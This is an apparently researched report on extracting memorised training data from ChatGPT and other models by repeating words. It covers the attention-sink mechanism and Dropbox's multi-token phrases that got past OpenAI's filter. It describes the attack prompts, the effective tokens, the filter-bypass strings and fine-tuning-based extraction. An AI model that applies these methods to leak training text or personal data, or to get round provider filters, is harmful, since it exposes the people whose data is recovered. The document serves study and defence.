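A match under these rules is good evidence of memorisation. The model could not have copied the passage from the prompt, which contained only the instruction and the repeated word, and it answered without searching the web. A match is weaker evidence when the text is predictable. For example, the output included an alphabetical list of countries, which a model could produce by sorting names it knows.

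The method also misses memorised text that is absent from the collection or that the model reproduces with a small change. The number of matches is therefore a lower bound on how much memorised text the outputs contain.

### What ChatGPT produced

With 200 dollars' worth of queries, the researchers recovered over 10,000 different sequences. Nasr and colleagues report 27,171 for the same budget. Neither figure is a count of separate documents. For example, four of the 100 longest sequences contain the same text about a silent-film actor, each taken from a different stretch of output.

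The longest sequence, from a website's terms of service, had over 4,000 characters, and several hundred had more than 1,000. Over 93 per cent of the sequences appeared only once in all the output, about 4 per cent appeared twice, and 0.05 per cent ten times or more, so the model was not just repeating a few famous texts.

About 3 per cent of the tokens produced by the attack were copied from training text, 150 times the rate with ordinary prompts and about three times the rate of the instruct model. Both multiples depend on the baseline. In a smaller run reported in the 2025 version, with 1,000 prompts for each model, the chat model copied 0.08 per cent of its tokens and the instruct model 2.48 per cent. Compared with those figures, the attack's rate is less than 40 times the ordinary one, which is still a large increase, and only slightly above that of the instruct model.

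The recovered text came from many kinds of source:

- whole poems, including Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", and paragraphs from novels, after prompts with the words "poem" or "book"
- the complete abstract of an article in *Nature* and bibliographic details of hundreds of other papers
- program code, mostly JavaScript that had probably remained in web pages after poor cleaning
- explicit material, dating sites and text about guns and war, especially when the repeated word was itself explicit
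- web addresses with random characters in them, and an exact bitcoin address
- standard text such as copyright notices and sequences of dates

Though short, the random strings are the strongest evidence in this list, because nobody can guess a bitcoin address. "The Raven" must also come from memory, but it appears on so many web pages that we can learn little about rarer texts from its recovery. Standard notices are the weakest evidence, because they too are widely copied and parts of them are predictable. In a few cases, the model joined two memorised texts, such as the wording of two software licences, so a matching passage doesn't guarantee that the text around it comes from the same document, or from any document.

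### Personal data

One output contained a person's email signature with their contact details. To find out how common this was, the researchers examined 15,000 outputs. They used search patterns to find phone and fax numbers, email addresses and street addresses, and a language model to find other personal details, including names, birthdays and social media accounts. They then searched for each string in the web collection to check that ChatGPT had not invented it.

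They found memorised personal data in 16.9 per cent of the outputs. Of the outputs that seemed to contain personal data, 85.8 per cent contained data that also appeared in the collection. Most of the contact details were therefore not invented, though language models often invent plausible ones.

The 16.9 per cent refers to outputs of the attack and does not apply to normal conversations with ChatGPT. It covers a broad range of information and corresponds to about 2,500 outputs. The researchers report personal data of "dozens of individuals", so many outputs must have repeated the same details or contained those of businesses. The check was also less strict than the 50-token rule, because a common name or a date of birth is likely to occur somewhere in 9 terabytes of text even if the model made it up. An email address or a full phone number is much less likely to match by accident.

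Nasr and colleagues used only automatic search patterns and found strings that looked like phone numbers or email addresses in 1,455 of 15,309 divergent outputs, or 9.5 per cent. They warn that such tools make mistakes, and the count includes matches that may not be real.

### Some words worked much better than others

The attack worked only with words that are a single token in the model's vocabulary. When a word had several tokens, the model either kept repeating it without moving on to other text or replied that the task would not be productive.

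The results also varied greatly among single-token words. Repeating "company" produced training text over 164 times as often as repeating "know". Some words made the model diverge less often, and some led to less training text even after it had diverged. Of the hundred or so tokens compared, "company" and "one" produced the most training text, while "thing" and "to" produced almost none. "Poem", the best-known example, was near the middle.

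A tester who tried only "know" or "to" might have concluded that the attack did not work. The overall rate also depends on which words the researchers chose and how often they used each one, so it is not a fixed property of the model.

A model can diverge without producing training text. Nasr and colleagues ran the repetition probe on 12 open models, and all of them diverged at least some of the time. The Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters diverged in 85.3 per cent of cases, and the similarly sized OPT model in 32.3 per cent. But Pythia produced memorised text in less than 0.05 per cent of cases, and LLaMA 65B in less than 0.14 per cent.

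These models had memorised a lot of text. When prompted with short snippets from Wikipedia, LLaMA 65B produced 2.9 million different 50-token sequences from the web collection in a billion tokens of output. When prompted with a repeated word, it continued with something else. The repetition attack is therefore not a general test of how much a model has memorised, even if the model readily stops repeating the word.

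### Checking the matches by hand

The web collection was only a substitute for OpenAI's data, so the researchers checked how much memorised text it missed. They took 494 outputs, divided them into 50-token sequences and searched for each sequence on Google. They counted a sequence as memorised if a web page contained nearly the same text. The Google searches found memorised text in 150 of the 494 outputs, compared with 70 for the automatic search.

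Missing pages explain some of this difference, but the two methods also used different criteria. The people searching by hand accepted small changes in wording, while the automatic method counted an output only if exact 50-token matches covered at least 80 per cent of it. Some of the other 80 outputs may therefore have contained slightly altered text from the collection, or only a short passage from it.

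The researchers also counted the matches in random parts of the collection, and the results suggested that it was nearly large enough. A 200-gigabyte part, about a fiftieth of the whole, contained nearly 20 per cent of the matches. They fitted a curve to results from a quarter of the data, and it predicted the total for the full collection almost perfectly. The same curve predicted that doubling the collection would add only about 20 per cent more matches.

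This prediction assumes that the additional text would resemble the text already there. A collection's size mattered less than its contents. RefinedWeb is more than twice as large as The Pile but contained fewer of the memorised sequences, and almost all of those found in RedPajama were also in another collection. More text of the same kind would therefore have added little, but books, forums or licensed material missing from all four collections might have added much more.

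### From 10,000 sequences to a gigabyte

The researchers stopped after spending 200 dollars. Most of the sequences they found had appeared only once, so more queries would clearly have produced new ones. They estimated the total number of sequences with methods that biologists use to count animals.

One of these is to catch N fish in a lake, mark them and put them back. If a later catch of K fish contains L marked ones, the estimated population is

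NK / L

If 1,000 fish are marked and a later catch of 500 includes 50 of them, the estimated population is 10,000. The method assumes that every fish is equally easy to catch. If some are much easier to catch, they turn up in both catches, so the later catch contains too many marked fish and the estimate is too low. Memorised sequences cause the same problem because a model produces some of them far more readily than others.

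The researchers therefore used the Good–Turing estimator, which does not need this assumption. In its simplest form, the probability that the next observation will be something new is

P(new) ≈ n₁ / N

where n₁ is the number of sequences seen exactly once and N is now the number of all observations, including repeats. If over 93 per cent of the sequences have appeared only once, this probability is roughly 0.8, so about four out of five further matches would be new. The researchers used a refined version of the formula and simulated one draw after another, updating the counts each time. They arrived at a lower bound of 1.5 million different 50-token sequences.

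They called this number "likely an exceptionally poor estimate". They had tested the method on GPT-Neo 6B, where they could generate far more text. The estimator predicted about 3.6 million different sequences from a billion tokens of output, but they found over 30 million when they generated 500 times as much text. The predictions became reliable only after about 500 million extracted sequences, and the researchers had less than a thousandth as many for ChatGPT.

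The researchers then plotted the number of different sequences found against the amount of text generated. ChatGPT's curve rose faster than that of any open model. If ChatGPT's curve continued in roughly the same way as GPT-Neo's, ChatGPT would eventually produce hundreds of millions of different 50-token sequences, or about a gigabyte of training text. The researchers thought the true figure was probably higher.

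The 200 million 50-token sequences amount to a gigabyte only if most of them overlap. Fifty tokens are about 250 characters, so without overlap the sequences would fill 50 gigabytes. But a 100-token passage contains 51 different 50-token sequences, each starting one token after the last, so each additional sequence adds only one new token.

The estimate assumes that ChatGPT's supply of memorised text would run out in the way GPT-Neo's did, which the data cannot test. ChatGPT's curve was almost straight over the range the researchers observed, so the supply was not yet running out, but the curve does not show where it would. The two models also differ in training data, tuning and probably size, and the researchers prompted them differently. The peer-reviewed version leaves out the gigabyte figure and says only that a determined attacker could extract far more than the researchers did, a weaker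 claim that their results support well.

The researchers suspected that ChatGPT had memorised so much because OpenAI trained it on the same text many times. Companies often train a model for longer than is efficient for its size, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. Good text is limited, so long training means repeating it. The researchers tested open models that others had trained on the same data between one and 44 times, and the models with more repetitions had memorised a larger share of it. OpenAI has not said how often it repeated its data, so this explanation remains a guess for ChatGPT.

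### Known training text fails the standard test

The standard test gives a model the beginning of a training text and checks whether it produces the next 50 tokens. When a production model fails this test, an outsider usually can't tell why. But after the repetition attack, the researchers had thousands of passages that ChatGPT had already reproduced word for word.

The researchers took the 1,000 longest passages that gpt-3.5-turbo had written out after repeating a word, removed the last 50 tokens of each, and prompted the model with the rest. It produced the correct ending in only 3.5 per cent of cases and differed by up to five tokens in another 4 per cent. In more than 90 per cent of cases, it failed to complete a passage it had previously written out in full.

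They then gave the same beginnings to gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which OpenAI had not tuned for conversation. It completed 75 per cent of them exactly and 84 per cent with at most five words wrong, even though the researchers had extracted none of these passages from it. OpenAI had probably fine-tuned the two models on different data, so the passages that both can reproduce most likely come from their shared pre-training and survived fine-tuning.

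The researchers attributed the chat model's failure to its tuning. The conversation template may also have contributed, because the chat model received each beginning as a message to answer, while the instruct model could continue it directly. The experiment does not separate these two effects. In a later experiment, Nasr and colleagues fine-tuned the chat model to continue texts, and it then completed over 75 per cent of a similar set of passages, which shows that it had still contained the memorised text before this fine-tuning.

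These 1,000 passages are the longest ones the repetition attack had extracted, not a random sample of what ChatGPT had memorised, so the 3.5 per cent may not apply to other texts. It does measure how often the standard test detects memorisation in these passages, all of which ChatGPT had certainly memorised.

A test with such a low success rate says almost nothing when it fails. Suppose a tester thinks it equally likely that a chat model has or has not memorised a certain passage, and that a model that has not memorised it never completes it. After a failed test, the probability that the model has memorised it is

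0.965 × 0.5 / (0.965 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5) ≈ 0.49

so the failure has lowered it from 50 per cent to 49 per cent. With the instruct model's success rate of 75 per cent, a failure would lower it to 20 per cent.

Testing many passages can reveal that a chat model has memorised some text, but it can still underestimate how much. Suppose a model has memorised 100 of the 10,000 passages in a test and completes each of those 100 with a probability of 3.5 per cent. There is a 97 per cent chance that it will complete at least one. But it would complete only three or four on average, so the tester might report that the model had memorised 0.035 per cent of the sample instead of 1 per cent.

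The researchers concluded that both a chat model and its base model need testing. OpenAI had not released the base model of gpt-3.5-turbo, so only OpenAI could have tested it.

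## Why long repetition makes a model abandon the task

A model repeating a single-token word stops suddenly. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* measures this on gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, because OpenAI's interface returned token probabilities for that model but not for the chat model. After about 250 repetitions, the probability of repeating the word once more fell rapidly from 90 per cent to below 0.1 per cent. For words of two or three tokens, it was still above 99 per cent after several thousand repetitions.

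Short runs have the opposite effect. Wang (2026), in *When More Becomes Less*, gave three open models the same noun up to 30 times and measured the probability that it would come next. The probability rose with the number of copies and levelled off at about 20, so the drop at 250 doesn't continue a slow decline. Length alone can't cause the drop either, since several thousand repetitions of a three-token word make a far longer text than 250 repetitions of a single token. Testers later reported that some phrases of several tokens also worked, so single tokens and longer words don't always differ.

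### Repetition as an imitation of a document boundary

Developers train models on inputs of a fixed length. They make these inputs by joining documents end to end, usually with a boundary token between them, and cutting the result into equal pieces. The text before a boundary token rarely helps predict the text after it, so the model learns to ignore everything before that token.

In *Little Bobby*, Carlini (2023) describes what this can look like in a chat product. He asked GPT-4 for help with code for GPT-2's tokenizer, and the answer suddenly turned to obesity. GPT-4 had output its own end-of-document token and then started an unrelated document. Carlini guessed that OpenAI's software ended a response only at the separate token that marks the end of a conversation.

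Users can't cause this directly, because OpenAI prevents them from entering the token. The researchers who attacked ChatGPT suspected that a long repetition has a similar effect. They tested the idea on LLaMA 7B, which also diverges. At each repeated token, they compared the last layer's attention query, an internal vector, with the one at the beginning-of-sequence token. The two quickly became more similar as the token repeated. Ordinary text sampled from a random prompt showed no such trend. Positions with similar internal vectors lead to similar predictions, so the model may have continued as if it were at the start of a document.

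This is suggestive evidence from one model, and LLaMA 7B produced no training text when it diverged. The comparison also doesn't show why the vectors become similar. Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, looked for the cause inside the model.

### How the first token becomes an attention sink

A language model processes its input in layers and keeps a list of numbers, called the hidden state, for each position in the input. Each layer has an attention block, which passes information between positions, and a feed-forward block, which processes each position separately.

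An attention block contains several units called heads. In each head, every position i has a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ, all computed from its hidden state. The head compares the query with the keys of all positions up to and including i, and turns the results into weights:

αᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d)

Here m runs from 1 to i, and d is the length of the query vector. The head's output at position i is the weighted average of the values:

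outputᵢ = αᵢ₁v₁ + αᵢ₂v₂ + … + αᵢᵢvᵢ

A head's attention weights always add up to 1, so it has to attend to something even when no earlier token is relevant. In trained models, most of this spare weight goes to the first token, whatever that token is. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, reports that the first token in LLaMA and other widely used models often receives the largest weight in 98 per cent of heads. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) found in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* that the first token's value vector in Llama 3 8B is unusually small, so attending to it adds little to the output.

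For this to work, the model has to identify the first token. Yona and colleagues traced how it does this, mainly in Llama 2 7B. In the heads of the first attention layer, a token's query is nearly at right angles to its own key, so each token gives more weight to other tokens than to itself. The first token has no earlier tokens to attend to, so its weight on itself is 1 and the output is its own value vector, v₁. This output is so distinctive that one unit in the following feed-forward block perfectly separates first tokens from all others.

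In the next layer, two neurons, which Yona and colleagues call sink neurons, respond to this difference by adding very large numbers to the first token's hidden state. Later layers then attend to the enlarged state.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, independently found the enlargement in the same feed-forward block of Llama 2 7B. They also worked out why it is so large. For a few entries of the hidden state, the block's output is approximately

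λ (s · h)²

where h is the block's input, s a fixed direction and λ a very large number. An input that lies along s therefore produces an enormous output, while other inputs produce ordinary ones. A moderate difference after the first attention layer is enough to set the first token apart for most of the remaining layers.

### Why a long run looks like a first token

The first attention layer has no direct signal for position. In effect, it detects a token whose attention output contains no other token's value, and a run of identical tokens also meets this condition. If every position has the value v, the weighted average is v however the head distributes its weights, so the output is the same as for a single token on its own.

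In a real prompt, an instruction comes before the repeated word, so the average also includes the values of the instruction's tokens. Yona and colleagues prove that the instruction's influence shrinks toward zero as the word is repeated more times. Informally, if k fixed tokens are followed by n copies of some token, then as n increases, the hidden state at the last copy approaches the one the model would compute if the repeated token were the entire input.

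The proof for one layer relies on the fact that the scores in a head can differ only by a limited amount. No token can then receive a weight greater than e^δ/n, where δ is a constant that depends on the model's weights. The k tokens of the instruction together receive at most k times as much. If r is the length of the longest value vector, the difference between the two attention outputs is at most

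2rk e^δ / n

which shrinks to zero as n grows.

The constant can matter a lot in practice. With a ten-token instruction and 1,000 copies, equal weights would give the instruction about 1 per cent of the attention. If each instruction token received 20 times the weight of a copy, the instruction would get about 17 per cent, and its share would not fall to 2 per cent until there were 10,000 copies.

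The argument requires only that the copies of the repeated token have identical value vectors. This is true of any token, whatever its meaning, frequency or place in the training data. The choice of token can affect how quickly the hidden state converges, but not whether it does.

The published proof omits a step for later layers. It treats each later layer's output as if it depended only on the last position, but attention also draws on the earlier copies, and those just after the instruction have not yet converged. The conclusion still holds because, for any chosen degree of similarity, only a fixed number of early copies fall short of it, so their share of the attention also shrinks as the run grows.

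The same reasoning may explain why words of two or three tokens behaved differently. Repeating such a word cycles through tokens with different values, and their average does not become the value of any single token, however long the run is.

The theorem applies only if the model's information about position affects queries and keys but not values. This is true of rotary position embeddings, which all the models in the experiments use. GPT-3 adds a learned vector for each position to the token's embedding, so two copies of a word have different values. OpenAI has not published the design of gpt-3.5-turbo, the model that first showed the effect, so the theorem may not apply to it.

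### Experiments on the circuit

A theorem about ever longer runs doesn't give the number of copies a real model needs, so Yona and colleagues gave Llama 2 a short prefix followed by up to 500 copies of "cat", "dog", "the" or "bla". They compared the first attention layer's output with its output for the word alone, and the difference shrank clearly within that range. With more copies, the hidden states of the repeated tokens also grew until they were about as large as that of the beginning-of-sequence token.

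The number of repetitions needed to create an attention sink varied almost ninefold between models.

| Model | Repetitions needed | Sink neurons found |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-1 7B | 450 | 1 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1,000 | 2 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 1,200 | 2 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 4,000 | 2 |

All four figures are higher than the about 250 repetitions after which gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct stopped. The measurements aren't equivalent, since the four figures concern hidden states and the 250 concerns output, but the gap is another reason not to assume that OpenAI's model works in exactly the same way.

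To test whether the sink neurons cause the enlargement, the researchers set the neurons' output to zero. In all four models, the hidden states of both the beginning-of-sequence token and the repeated tokens became much smaller. This is good evidence that the same neurons enlarge both, but it doesn't yet show that the enlargement makes the model abandon the repetition.

A patch to the model provides some evidence for that. It records a sink neuron's value at the second token of the input, where the neuron is normally inactive, and reuses that value at every later position. The first token keeps its enlarged state, so the normal attention sink remains. Yona and colleagues report that the patch prevents the divergence, but they support this with a few examples and give no success rate.

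They also ran LLaMA-1, Llama 2 and Mistral on five standard benchmarks before and after the patch. Scores changed by −1.83 to +0.97 percentage points, which they consider negligible. Mistral's score fell on all five tests, by 0.48 to 1.11 points, so the patch may slightly impair that model. Unlike the patch, a filter that rejects exact repetition does not remove the cause of the divergence.

### Tests by other groups

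Gu and colleagues had already given several models inputs of 64 identical tokens, with no instruction before them. They counted the attention heads in which the first token received more than 30 per cent of the attention on average. In Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, the share of such heads was 92 to 99 per cent on ordinary text, 75 to 91 per cent on random tokens, and zero on one repeated token.

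The disappearance of the sink is compatible with the later account, because Gu and colleagues also proved that identical tokens at the start of an input get identical hidden states in models of this kind. Every copy's hidden state is enlarged as a first token's would be, so the attention divides among all the copies. GPT2-XL, which adds position vectors to its embeddings, kept most of its sink, which appeared in 62 per cent of heads, compared with 77 per cent on ordinary text.

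*Attention Needs to Focus* (Fu, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports the same contrast when "the" is repeated. Llama 2 and BLOOM lost the sink, while GPT-2 kept it. OpenAI's gpt-oss also kept it. That model adds a learned term to the denominator of the attention formula, so its heads don't have to give all their weight to actual tokens. This design might make the model less prone to divergence, but Fu and colleagues did not test that.

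Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026) test the account by Yona and colleagues most directly, in *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*. They ran five models on ordinary text and forced the 16th token to attend only to itself. If the account is right, this token should become a sink. The share of heads in which it became one rose from under 1 per cent to 84 per cent in Llama 2 7B, 74 per cent in Llama 3.2 3B, 51 per cent in Qwen2 7B and 47 per cent in Pythia 1B. In Mistral 7B v0.3, the share rose only from 4 to 15 per cent. Changing the position information in the first token's key had little effect in most of the models.

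Kiya and colleagues then used repeated tokens to find out which aspect of self-attention matters. In Llama 3.2 3B, a run of 64 identical tokens had enlarged hidden states at every position, although each token spread its attention over the whole run. So a token can have an enlarged hidden state without attending only to itself, as long as all the values it receives are the same as its own. When they inserted one different token near the start, the enlargement remained in the tokens before it and subsided in those after it. This helps explain why a run that follows an instruction needs hundreds or thousands of copies to show the effect, whereas a run with nothing before it shows it immediately. In Mistral and Pythia 1B, the results were weaker and depended on which tokens the researchers chose.

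In another experiment relevant to the document-boundary hypothesis, they swapped the beginning-of-sequence token with the token in 16th place. The special token still became a sink in 76 per cent of heads in Llama 2, and the ordinary token now in first place was a sink in 92 per cent. Either the special token or the first position can therefore produce a sink, and a repeated word imitates only the first position. In training, that position often falls in the middle of a document, because developers cut the joined text without regard to where documents begin. The 2023 hypothesis was therefore close, but a word that looks like the first token of an input does not necessarily signal a new document.

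Two other studies disagree about how closely the enlarged hidden states and the sinks are connected. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) treats the sinks as a consequence of the first token's hidden state suddenly growing at a particular layer. Sun and colleagues changed how a model rescales its hidden states between blocks, which suppressed the enlargement but preserved the sinks. In models with the usual design, the enlargement still seems to come first. A model built differently might produce sinks in another way, and patching its sink neurons might then have no effect.

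These studies support the claim that a long run of identical tokens triggers the mechanism for first tokens. But they measured attention and hidden states, and did not test whether the model then stops repeating. The evidence that it does is still the patch and its few examples.

Errors on repetitive prompts can have causes other than an attention sink. Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, asked Llama 3.2 1B to count ten copies of "apple", and it always answered 8. The correct number could be read from the model's hidden states in every layer after the embeddings, and its attention was not unusually concentrated on a few of the copies. A feed-forward block near the end of the model replaced the correct number with the wrong one.

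### Why training text comes out is still unknown

Yona and colleagues say that their work does not explain why a model that has abandoned the task produces training text. Their theorem suggests that once the instruction no longer has any influence, the model should continue as it would after an input consisting only of "poem" or "company". That may be why ChatGPT's output was often related to the repeated word. It does not explain why the output would be memorised, because a model continuing from the word "poem" could make up a new poem.

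The evidence for the circuit and the evidence for the leak also come from different models. Researchers have found the circuit in the LLaMA family, whose models diverge but almost never produce training text afterwards, even though LLaMA 65B has memorised a great deal. The circuit therefore can't by itself explain why ChatGPT produced thousands of memorised passages. Only OpenAI can check whether it was involved, because nobody else can examine ChatGPT's weights.

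Yona and colleagues give an example of leakage from Pythia 12B, whose training data are public. After 50 repetitions of "as", the model produced an explanation of 3D printing, in which a digital model is sliced into layers and printed one layer at a time. They call this a rephrasing of a web page in the training data. It is weak evidence of memorisation, because the output is not even a near-verbatim copy, and the two texts share the basic steps of the process and a few technical terms, as almost any two introductions to 3D printing would. The link to the circuit is also uncertain, because 50 repetitions are far fewer than any of the four models in the table needed, and the paper identifies no sink neurons in Pythia 12B.

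Differences between words raise a similar problem. In Llama 2, repeating "Another", "bit" or "dust" did not create attention sinks. The theorem therefore can't predict which words will work in practice, although this result doesn't refute it, since these words might need more copies than the researchers used. With ChatGPT, some words led to less training text than others even after the model had diverged. The cause of that difference must act after the model has stopped repeating the word, but the circuit explains only why it stops.

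## Repetition probes after OpenAI's fix

When CPO Magazine covered the attack on ChatGPT, OpenAI had made no public statement about it, and the magazine could not tell how extensive the reported fix was. Most of the evidence about OpenAI's countermeasures comes from people who tried the attack again.

404 Media's *Google researchers attack convinces ChatGPT to reveal its training data* describes a failed attempt, with the request summarised as "Repeating 'poem' request denied". The Decoder's *Research team exploits ChatGPT vulnerability to extract training data* describes a reporter's test of GPT-3.5 through Microsoft's Azure cloud, which still had some success. OpenAI may therefore have changed its own service but not the model, though one reporter's test isn't enough to confirm this.

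OpenAI's terms of use already prohibited attempts to reverse engineer its services or discover the underlying components of its models. The clause does not mention repetition, so whether the probe breaks the terms is open to interpretation. OpenAI also had a financial reason to stop such requests, since repeating a word up to the output limit uses far more computing time than giving an ordinary answer.

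### Blocking a prompt does not remove the text

The researchers had expected such a fix. Their summary of the attack, *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT* (2023), distinguishes a vulnerability, a flaw in a system, from an exploit, a way to take advantage of it. Some websites, for example, paste whatever a visitor types into a database command. An attacker can exploit this flaw by typing "drop table", which deletes data. The operator can block every request containing those words, but the flaw remains and other harmful commands still get through.

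The repeated-word prompt used on ChatGPT exploited two vulnerabilities that the researchers identified, which are that language models can diverge and that they memorise training text. A filter for repeated words removes neither, because it checks the model's input or output and doesn't change the weights, where the memorised text is stored.

### Dropbox finds a gap in the filter

The file-storage company Dropbox uses OpenAI's models in its products. In April 2023, its security team found that long repeated strings could make these models ignore their instructions, and by October it had traced the problem to repeated tokens. Breitenbach and Wood (2024), in *Bye Bye Bye*, describe a test in which the team placed 16,000 copies of " dog" between a question about the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* and one about the meaning of life. GPT-3.5 ignored the first question and repeated "It is to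 be a good person" until it reached the token limit. The model failed to follow the prompt but revealed no training text.

By 4 January 2024, OpenAI's interface was rejecting prompts that contained many copies of the single token " I", but the filter did not yet cover phrases of several tokens. On 8 January, the team sent 2,048 copies of " jq_THREADS", a two-token phrase they had found by chance, to GPT-3.5. The model responded with a description of jq, a program that processes structured data.

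Breitenbach and Wood compared this description by hand with the program's documentation on GitHub and found matching runs of 11, 43, 21 and 37 tokens in four sentences. They call this a match of over 100 "sequential" tokens, but the 112 tokens are in four separate runs, and none reaches the 50 tokens that the 2023 study required.

The output is still good evidence of memorisation. Two of the runs are much longer than 25 tokens, the longest accidental overlap in the 2023 study, and the prompt contained the program's name but none of these sentences. However, a program's standard description often appears on many websites, so the result is only weak evidence about memorisation of rarer text.

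The next day, the team sent 12,000 copies of "/goto maiden", another two-token phrase, to a version of GPT-4 that accepts long inputs. The model responded with Genesis 24:16–27, in wording very close to the 2016 English Standard Version. The passage describes Rebekah at the well, so the word "maiden" may have prompted it. With 13,000 copies, the output also included verses from 2 Samuel and Esther. Some runs with the same phrase did not produce the Genesis passage.

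Breitenbach and Wood give no token count for the Genesis match, which was not exact. They say they could not get this wording by asking GPT-4 for every version of verse 16 it could produce. This suggests that the repetition brought out wording that a direct request did not, but GPT-4's recall of a Bible passage is no more surprising than ChatGPT's recall of "The Raven".

The article documents one matched output from GPT-3.5 and two from GPT-4, and refers to another from GPT-3.5 in the team's code repository. It doesn't report how many phrases the team tried, so the success rate is unknown. According to Breitenbach and Wood, OpenAI confirmed that the findings for both models were training data extraction. OpenAI can search the training data, which outsiders can't, but it didn't publish what it checked.

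### Why two-token phrases worked this time

These results seem to contradict the 2023 paper *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, in which words of several tokens did not work. In that study, the repetition came mainly from the model's own output, while Dropbox's successful prompts already contained thousands of copies of the repeated text.

Another Dropbox test suggests that this difference matters. The team sent GPT-4 a short request to repeat " poem secret", also two tokens, forever. The model produced more than 10,700 tokens in just under ten minutes, all repetitions of the phrase. When GPT-4 had to write the repetition itself, it behaved much as GPT-3.5 had in 2023. But the phrases also differed, and the team had written a script to search for combinations that worked, so " jq_THREADS" and "/goto maiden" may be exceptions.

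The attention-sink explanation does not cover these cases, because it requires a run of identical tokens.

The two groups also report different results for GPT-4, but they can both be correct. Nasr and colleagues report that their repetition attack worked on GPT-3.5 but not on GPT-4. Their standard prompt contained 50 copies of a single token, whereas Dropbox's "/goto maiden" prompt filled about 24,000 tokens. Nasr and colleagues were also looking for an attack that produced large amounts of training text, which Dropbox did not show for GPT-4.

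### The second filter and the time limit

Dropbox reported its findings to OpenAI on 24 January 2024. Five days later, the team found that the interface also rejected repeated phrases of several tokens, including " jq_THREADS".

OpenAI also added a time limit on its servers. Some requests to repeat a phrase forever had run for ten minutes before the connection failed, and Breitenbach and Wood estimated that a complete response could take about 30 minutes. They warned that an attacker could use such requests to overload an application or run up its costs. OpenAI did not confirm this as a bug, but by 29 January its servers were ending long requests with a message recommending a lower limit on output length.

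### Fine-tuning brings memorised text back

Neither filter affected the second method in the peer-reviewed version of the ChatGPT study. Nasr and colleagues fine-tuned chat models to go back to continuing a text instead of answering it, then repeated their earlier test with 1,000 Wikipedia snippets for each model. The table gives ranges because they used two sets of fine-tuning examples.

| Model | Copied tokens before fine-tuning | Copied tokens after fine-tuning |
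|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.08% | 4.27–16.87% |
| GPT-4 | 0.60% | 4.80–11.35% |
| Llama 2 Chat 70B | 0.0% | 0.12–1.44% |

After fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 produced at least one copied sequence in up to 23.7 per cent of its outputs, compared with 0.29 per cent before. Under the repetition attack, copied text had made up about 3 per cent of the same model's output tokens.

A fine-tuned model might repeat its fine-tuning examples, many of which also appear on the web. Nasr and colleagues checked for this in the models with the highest rates. None of the 50-token sequences GPT-3.5 copied came from the examples. For GPT-4, 94 of 195,382 did, and these were meaningless lists of two-letter strings. The rest of the copied text must therefore have come from earlier training.

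The fine-tuned models produced much less contact information than the repetition attack. Automatic searches found phone numbers or email addresses in three outputs from GPT-3.5 and two from GPT-4, compared with 9.5 per cent of the attack's divergent outputs. The amount of copied text alone is therefore a poor measure of privacy risk.

Meta published both the base and chat versions of Llama 2, so the two can be compared. The 70-billion-parameter base model copied 4.11 per cent of its tokens, while after fine-tuning the chat model copied at most 1.44 per cent. Nasr and colleagues suggest that a stronger attack might recover the rest. But Meta's fine-tuning may have erased some of what the base model had memorised, and the experiment can't distinguish these possibilities.

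Newer models can also reproduce memorised text. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues used fine-tuning to extract long passages of books from GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1.

### Repetition tests of newer models

The most recent sizeable repetition test of a named production model seems to be Nasr and colleagues' test of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model. Gemini diverged in 44 per cent of 3,750 outputs, or about 1,650. Of the tokens in those outputs, 0.35 per cent were copied from training text, and the copied passages came from 23 documents. Like the open models, Gemini diverged readily but rarely produced training text afterwards.

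The security company Palo Alto Networks tested a range of generative AI products on the web in 2025 and reported that one was still vulnerable to the repeated-token attack. The company classes the attack as a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's restrictions. In its summary, it does not name the product or give a count of passages matched to known text. The finding shows that at least one product lacked an effective filter, but not how much its model had memorised.

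No comparable results seem to be available for any named production model released in 2025 or 2026, although a small test could easily have gone unnoticed. Ahmed and colleagues tested production models in August and September 2025, but they asked the models to continue text from books and did not use repetition.

Security scanners, which run collections of known attacks against a model, could produce such results routinely. In *dropbox repeated token attack*, a GitHub user called dchiitmalla proposed adding Dropbox's test to garak, a scanner from the chip company NVIDIA. The proposal was still open in August 2025. Interest in the test evidently continued after OpenAI's fix, but the proposal doesn't show which repetition tests garak already contained or whether other scanners include any.

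### What a refusal or a cut-off reply can show

Even a current scan might return only refusals. If a filter rejects every prompt with 1,000 copies of a word, the model never receives the prompt, so the refusal shows nothing about what the model has memorised. A refusal is just as uninformative if the developer has trained the model to decline all requests for endless repetition.

A time limit causes a similar problem because it can end a run before the model diverges. Even after divergence, a short output may end before any memorised text appears. In the fine-tuned models' outputs that contained memorised text, the first memorised token came on average at position 71 for GPT-3.5 and 104 for GPT-4, so a tester who stopped after 50 tokens would have missed much of that text.

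Some interruptions suggest that a model has memorised the text it was starting to write. Nasr and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 seemed to stop after a few tokens whenever its output belonged to an article named in the *New York Times* lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. They concluded that a filter was comparing the output with those articles. Such a filter acts only after the model has begun to write matching text. A match of a few tokens could be chance, but fine-tuned versions of GPT-4, to which the filter did not apply, reproduced longer parts of several of the articles.

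A model can also refuse after producing part of a text. In one test by Ahmed and colleagues, GPT-4.1 refused to continue a book, but only after they had recovered about 4 per cent of it.

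## Probing with names and with planted random strings

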